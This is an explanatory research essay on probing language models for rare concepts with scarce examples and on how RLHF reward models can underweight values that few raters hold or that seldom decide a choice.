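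Testing a probe on held-out examples can reveal memorization, but a rare concept leaves few positive examples to hold out. If a probe detects nine of ten positives, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Cross-validation makes better use of a small set by splitting it into parts and testing on each part after training on the rest. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) applied this method to 80 examples of noun-shape pairings that small language models had learned. It reports that probes identified the correct shape out of ten 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% after the labels were shuffled. Yet the models could not extend the pattern to new nouns, so even a successful probe may detect a set of learned examples rather than a general concept.

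### Control tasks

A probe can also pass a held-out test by memorizing words that occur in both the training and the test texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

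Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an older language model, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on this task and 71.2% on a control task in which each word was assigned a random label. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned almost any assignment of labels to words. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, since the real task took fewer examples to learn than the control task.

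Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to what a representation encodes. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes random labels easier to learn too.

A probe for a rare concept with one fixed name could succeed just by recognizing the name, so the test should include texts that describe the concept without naming it. Shuffled labels can check for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because the probes could have exploited that position. The real probes' AUC still exceeded that of the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar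 length or on the same topic could rule out those shortcuts too.

### False alarms at low prevalence

A probe that works well on a balanced test can be nearly useless for finding a rare concept in ordinary text. If the concept occurs in a fraction *π* of texts, and the probe catches a fraction *r* of these and raises false alarms on a fraction *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

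precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Suppose that one text in 10,000 contains the concept, and the probe flags 95% of the texts that contain it and 1% of those that don't. In a million texts, the probe finds 95 of the 100 that contain the concept but also flags 9,999 others, so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test set, because a probe with no false alarms on 1,000 negatives could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

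A high AUC can hide low precision on a rare concept, because AUC compares one positive with one negative however rare positives are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were correct, and if 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% would be. Precision measured in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two collections made up mostly or entirely of positives, but was 18.3% on a third, where 10.5% of examples were positive.

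In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected caught 91.4% of short attack requests and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of its alarms would be for real attacks. The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless prompt, and was 6.7% on harmless security questions. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model reduced the overall error.

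Low precision is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. In the example with a million texts, about one in 106 flagged texts is a true case, compared with one in 10,000 texts overall. This makes a mediocre probe useful for collecting natural examples. But the probe finds only the kinds of examples it can already detect, so a second probe trained on them could miss the same kinds.

### Examples written to order

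When natural examples are scarce, researchers often have a language model write more. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with one to ten spam emails and used GPT-4o mini to write others. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number of positives 10- or 20-fold with generated emails made performance worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style, and found that some of the generated emails were very similar. Since the generator wrote only positives, any habit of its style would have helped the probes identify the class.

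Having the same generator write the negatives removes this shortcut but can leave others. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one SAE entry had an AUC of 0.82 on a dataset for telling AI-written from human-written text, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. A probe trained directly on the activations also responded most to punctuation. Testing on held-out texts from the same dataset can't reveal this problem, because they have the same difference in punctuation.

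Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can do using such correlations alone. For each concept, they collected images that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged, such as images without a horse that it had classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples. None of the second probe's training images contained the concept, yet it averaged 74% on the real test, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. Much of the ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from things that tend to accompany the concept.

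Probes trained on generated examples can fall short even when the generator writes both classes. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on real and generated conversations of the same kinds. The probes trained on real conversations reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated ones leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added. Writing the generator's prompts from real samples raised some scores by up to 0.23. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that adding a few labeled examples from the real setting can markedly improve a probe trained on synthetic ones. If only a few real examples exist, at least some of them should go into the test set.

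### Probes and SAE features with few examples

An SAE might make up for scarce labels, because it has already learned a dictionary of concepts from unlabeled text. A probe trained on a few relevant entries has fewer weights to learn than one trained on all the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. For each question, they chose the method with the best validation score, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes did not improve the final result on average at any number of examples or share of positives.

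Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results from SAEs in tests on GPT-4o. They recorded each entry's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' main tests used only the last token. SAE probes beat ordinary ones at detecting harassment, violence and false answers, although in two of four tests they generalized worse to another language or format. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activity, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

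When they had few examples, Tillman and Mossing got the best results from a method that needs no SAE. They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question. The question probably causes the model to gather the relevant information in one place.

Negative examples are usually plentiful even when positives are rare. With one to ten positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim's best probes did better when trained on all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives. The AUC rose by 0.045 for spam, with 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 for dishonest answers, with 340. With 50 or more positives, the gain almost disappeared. Larger models tended to need fewer positives.

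Having many negatives also helps when searching for a single matching SAE entry. Suppose each of a million entries is active in a random 10% of texts. With five positives and five negatives, about six entries would by chance be active in every positive and no negative. With the same five positives but 100 negatives, the expected number of chance matches drops to about 0.0003.

All these experiments used scarce examples of common concepts. Spam, violence and dishonesty are common in training text, so the models probably represent them well. The results show how many labels a probe needs for a concept the model already represents, but not whether a model has a usable direction for a concept that was rare in its training text. Even a 5% share of positive examples is 500 times the prevalence in the false-alarm example.

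### What a failed probe can mean

If a probe for a rare concept does no better than guessing, the model may never have seen the concept or may have merged it with others. The model may also represent the concept nonlinearly, or the probe may have had too few examples. In the last two cases, the model represents the concept, but the probe doesn't detect it. The table shows what to expect from five checks if only one of these causes applies.

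| Check | Never seen | Merged | Nonlinear | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count mentions in the training data | Almost none | Often few | Any number | Any number |
| Test the model's behavior | Fails | Confuses similar concepts | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Add examples | No gain | No gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| Try a nonlinear probe | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Cut a common concept to the same number of examples | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

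Merging is easy to miss because a probe for a merged concept fails only when the negatives include the concepts it was merged with. If a model did not distinguish one London borough from the others, a probe for that borough could still do well against random texts by detecting London, but it would fail against texts about other boroughs.

**Counting mentions** requires open training data. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for some 10,000 terms in roughly a day, using 900 processors. But many concepts have no fixed name to search for, and they left out associations such as the one between pilots and men for a similar reason. They also say it is unclear whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to identify, so a high count doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work.

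**Testing behavior** can be as simple as asking the model whether a text contains the concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples for which the model knew the right answer, so that the model's ignorance could not explain a probe's failure. Correct answers show that the model has the concept, unless the prompt explained it. Wrong answers are less conclusive, since with enough training data, Tillman and Mossing's probes were much better at spotting GPT-4o's false answers to obscure questions than GPT-4o was when asked directly.

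**Varying the number of examples** shows whether accuracy is still rising. Checkervarty did this for three concepts, using 10 to 590 generated conversations and mainly Gemma 3 27B. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies reached half their eventual gain with a median of 22 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows instructions needed 164. Each kind of conversation took only about 7 to 11 examples, but learning one way of ignoring an instruction helped little with the others. A rare concept that takes many forms may therefore need examples of each.

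A probe's learning curve can look flat over small training sets and still rise with more data. With one generator's data, the AUC for following instructions rose only from 0.602 to 0.619 between 80 and 170 examples, but reached 0.710 at 590. Probes trained on real conversations from the test collections reached 0.98, so the information was in the model. Repeated random draws help separate a trend from chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) retrained its probes on about 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 of the data, with three random draws at each size and a control probe for every draw.

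A nonlinear probe can find concepts that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a text is ironic when cheerful words describe a bad event or gloomy words describe a good one. If the model has one direction for the tone of the words and another for the event, a linear probe on those two directions can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a small neural network can classify all four. The network also memorizes more easily, as the control tasks showed, so its failure on a small dataset is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the concept. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found that nonlinear probes for misconceptions did no better than linear ones, but cautions that 565 examples may be too few to rule out nonlinear encoding.

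Training probes on a common concept with equally few examples shows how much scarcity alone affects a probe. If only 12 positives exist for the rare concept, a researcher can draw 12 positives at random for a common concept that the model clearly knows, train a probe in the same way, and repeat this with many draws. If these probes usually fail too, the failure on the rare concept is uninformative. If they usually succeed, a shortage of labels is a less likely explanation for that failure. The comparison needs more than one common concept, because Checkervarty's three differed more than sevenfold in the number of examples they needed. The experiments on scarce data tested common concepts in this way, but none of them tested a rare concept alongside.

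## Values that few people hold or that seldom decide a choice

AI developers teach language models many values through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

A value can leave little trace in these comparisons for three reasons. Few people may hold it, as with the dietary rules of a small religion. Many people may hold it but seldom voice it, as when someone asks a chatbot about nursing homes without mentioning a fear of being a burden. Nearly everyone may hold it, but the two answers seldom differ on it. For example, most raters would object to an answer that betrays a confidence, but if neither answer does, they pick the clearer or friendlier one. A value that seldom decides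 a choice is the closest counterpart to an inert element, because collecting more comparisons of the same kind would still yield few that depend on it.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

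Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 95% of raters prefer A and 5% prefer B, the best gap is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

More raters in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but would not change it.

When developers train the language model, they usually maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer *y* with probability *π*₀(*y*) and the penalty has weight *β*, the best policy (the trained model's probabilities for each answer) is proportional to

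*π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. At a penalty weight of 1, the trained model gives B 5% of the time, which matches the raters. At 0.5, it gives B only about 0.3% of the time, and at 0.1, about once in six trillion answers. If the starting model instead gave B 10% of the time, the trained model would give B about 0.6% of the time at weight 1 and 0.03% at weight 0.5.

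One score per answer cannot show that raters fall into two groups with different preferences. The gap between the scores for A and B is 2.94 whether 5% of raters always prefer B or every rater prefers B 5% of the time. A model that nearly always gives A would suit everyone fairly well in the second case, but in the first it would fail the same people almost every time.

### Preference collapse

The scores in this example reproduce the raters' choices exactly, so a faulty reward model is not the cause of B's loss. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this loss preference collapse. Without a penalty, the best policy gives A every time, even if the majority for A is only 51%. Adding a penalty does not help an answer that the starting model never gives, because its probability stays at zero whatever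 its score.

Researchers drew pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Part of the imbalance may come from length, because a longer text is less likely to appear word for word. The measurement shows collapse between two particular texts, which can express the same opinion.

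Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the best policy match the reward model's preferences. In the example, B would again appear 5% of the time. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus applied to them too. A revised version gives the bonus only to answers whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. The old penalty still applies to answers below the threshold, so the method does little for a viewpoint that the starting model hardly ever expresses.

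### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that if the training pairs are drawn at random, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

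Borda count doesn't account for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. With invented numbers, suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant benefits students by 1.2 units on average, but they prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so mentioning it scores 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

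Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers is not enough to determine the spread. A 95% majority fits a gap of 1.64 with a combined spread of 1 as well as a gap of 3.29 with a combined spread of 2, so the method has to learn the spread from how answers fare in many different comparisons.

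Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the two standards.

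This is weaker evidence about small minorities, since each standard supplied half of the data. If two groups' scores for an answer differ by *d*, the variance is 0.25*d*² when the groups are equal in size but only 0.0475*d*² when one group makes up 5%. A small group therefore widens the range much less. A wide range also shows that raters disagree, but not which preferences go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), a paper from MIT, proves that in a standard model of choice, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which preferences go together, but asking raters for the best of three answers can.

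### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who record which rater made each choice can look for groups directly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each group. They move every rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. They train the language model to raise the average score of whichever group is currently worst off.

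To show the problem, they had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with conflicting tastes and fitted a single reward model to the combined choices. The table gives the percentage of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 |
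| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1 in the training data, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than coin flips would. If the average accuracy had weighted the groups in the same ratio, it would have been 68.9%, slightly higher than for the even mix, and nobody looking only at that average would have noticed the failure.

The researchers then trained language models based on Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answters with the original model's. On the same pair of groups, a model trained with the 10:1 reward model won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin won 57.5% and 60.0%. But MaxMin appears to have learned its groups from evenly divided raters, so it is fairer to compare it with a model trained with a single reward model on the even mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%.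 The researchers also fixed the number of groups at two, so the experiment does not show whether the method could find a group of 5% that nobody had suspected.

Other methods give each rater a personal reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a family of methods that build each model as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so fitting a new rater requires learning only a few weights. The shared functions are learned from all raters' data, so a value that few raters hold might have too little influence to shape any of them. This is an inference from the mathematics of low-rank approximation, which drops weak patterns from a table, and not a measured result.

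### When the answers do not differ

A simplified reward model shows why a value that seldom decides a choice is hard to learn. Suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum, in which *x*ₖ measures how well the answer meets value *k* and *w*ₖ is that value's weight. Each comparison then changes *w*ₖ in proportion to

(1 − *p*) × [*x*ₖ(chosen) − *x*ₖ(rejected)]

where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If both answers meet the value equally well, the difference is zero and the comparison does not affect the weight. If the answers differ on the value in one pair out of 1,000, then 100,000 comparisons contain only 100 that bear on it. If they never differ, the weight is undetermined, like the vector for krypton in a dataset without krypton. A real reward model is a neural network and might generalize from related values, so the effect may be weaker in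 practice.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Some answers differed on whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and others on whether they emphasized security (called survival values) or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

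The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Developers often collect comparisons by having a model produce four answers to one request. Such sets included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasized survival 30% of the time. Many people hold these values, but raters can choose an answer that reflects them only if they are shown one.

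To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favors one of the four values. When the comparisons used independently sampled answers, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models hardly beat the original at expressing that value. The win rate rose to about 70–90% when one model wrote all four answers together and was told to represent diverse values. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the value from such data but doesn't test whether people would like the answers.

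Changing what the answers contained would have helped far more than collecting more of the same comparisons. This remedy resembles the simulations that place noble gas atoms beside elements they never combine with.

Raters can also say which feature decided their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) tested this with a simulated user who chose mushrooms based on up to six features. Feedback about individual features helped most when only a few mattered to the user. This finding concerns users who care about few features, though, and a rater is unlikely to name a feature on which the answers never differ.

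How often a value appears in a dataset does not show how often it decides a choice. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labeled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's comparison data with one main value each. Information seeking was the main value in 37.0% of them, and justice and rights in 3.1%, the lowest share. The researchers then trained a classifier to label three whole datasets, where the share for justice and rights ranged from 0.04% to 1.76%. In the Anthropic data, it was 1.76% among both the chosen and the rejected answers. Each label covers the whole conversation, including the request that both answers share, so the shares could be equal whether justice decided many of these choices or almost none.

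### Opinions and values in models' answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the opinions expressed by nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 poll questions. All the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. People over 65 are a large group, so small group size alone cannot explain the result. Models trained with human feedback matched the US population less well than models trained without it, and one put more than 99% of its probability on approval of President Biden. Asking models to answer as members of a group improved the match only modestly.

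Results for recent models are mixed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's opinion and its country's. In 14% to 20% of cases, the models gave the group exactly the national figure, in effect merging it with the average. They answered in whole percentages, so rounding may explain some of this. When they gave the group a different figure, it differed in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

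*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports much worse results for six models, including GPT-6-sol, that answered as 640 invented people. The models got the direction of demographic differences right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons. Estimating a group's percentage differs from answering as one of its members, and a model might have information about the group that it does not use when answering as a member.

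A model can match a group's answers well overall and still omit a minority view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it omits the view of one person in ten. Small groups are also hard to measure. In a poll of 1,000 people, a 5% group has about 50 members, so a result of 50% within that group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Pollsters can reduce this error by pulling small groups' estimates toward the overall average, but that can erase a real difference.

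In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to label the values in 308,210 real conversations between Claude and its users. They found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than about 124 conversations. To protect privacy, they dropped any label found in only one or a few conversations, so these counts exclude the rarest values, just as a frequency cut-off excludes rare words.

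Users stated no value explicitly in 54.9% of the conversations. They surely had values in many of them, so a count of explicit statements underestimates how common seldom-voiced values are. Claude also stated values more explicitly when it resisted or redirected a request. A value can therefore influence many answers but go unmentioned until someone challenges it.

### Direct evidence and analogy

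The evidence for these claims about values varies in kind:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| One score per answer cannot record two groups | Follows from the formula |
| Training can push an answer below its share of raters | Proof, and tests on two small language models |
| A single reward model can fail a minority | Proof, and experiments with simulated raters |
| Models fail to learn a value when the answers do not differ on it | Experiments on two broad dimensions of values, with a simulated rater |
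| People's unvoiced values leave little trace in reward models | Inference from conversations, not tested on reward models |
| A rare value's vector merges with others inside a language model | Analogy with rare tokens and image classes |
| A sparse autoencoder lacks an entry for a rare value | Analogy with rare names |

The analogies in the last two rows are uncertain because a value differs from a word or an element. People can express respect for parents in many ways without using the term "filial piety", so a model's training data may contain a great deal about a value whose name is rare. A failed probe for the value would not show that the model lacks it either, since the probe may have had too few examples.

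The models Zhang and colleagues tested could express traditional values but seldom did so by default. An instruction to represent diverse values, which did not name any particular value, raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The analogy with noble gases is limited here, because a developer can write two answers that differ on almost any value, while nobody can make helium form compounds freely.

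### Keep, average or filter

When 95% of raters want answer A and 5% want answer B, a developer has to choose a rule for how often the model should give each answer, as well as a method for carrying it out. Maximizing the average score means giving B 0% of the time, and matching the raters' shares means giving it 5% of the time. If each group benefits equally from getting its preferred answer, helping the worst-off group as much as possible means giving B 50% of the time.

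The case for protecting rare values is strongest when the minority has much more at stake, as low-income students do with the Pell Grant. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian principle that society should do the most for whoever is worst off. But their rule would protect a group that makes up 0.1% of people as much as one that makes up 5%, whatever the smaller group wanted. Wu and Bodhwani point out a related problem with giving all viewpoints equal weight: splitting one viewpoint into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

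Averaging avoids both problems by counting each choice once, and it suits cases where a system has to take a single action. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticize Borda count for underweighting strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Some values are rare for good reason. Huang and colleagues found "sexual exploitation" and "amorality" among the values in Claude's answers, mostly in about 0.01% of conversations, and traced them to possible jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Obi and colleagues found that raters had preferred some answers that demeaned women. Santurkar and colleagues caution that matching human opinion more closely is undesirable when that opinion is racist.

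Developers cannot use frequency to decide which rare values to remove. "Filial piety" and "amorality" are both in the long tail, so a cut-off strict enough to remove one could remove both. Filtering by disagreement has a similar weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by the low end of its score range, which reduced the share of cases in which the reward model gave the higher score to a jailbroken answer from 25.1% to 13.4%. The same rule can lower the score of an answer that a small group needs and most people mildly dislike.

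Another option is to present several reasonable views in one answer, an aim called Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to do this, and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two new tests of how many human viewpoints an answer covers. This works for a question about policy, but not when the system has to act on one view. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Collective Constitutional AI gives the public part of that decision by drawing a model's principles from public deliberation. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Those results do not measure how well the process serves a group too small to win a vote.

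Removing a rare value from the data before training makes it harder to notice when the value appears. A developer can instead keep a record of the value and still train the model not to act on it. Huang and colleagues could report the possible jailbreaks only because their analysis had kept values found in about one conversation in 10,000.
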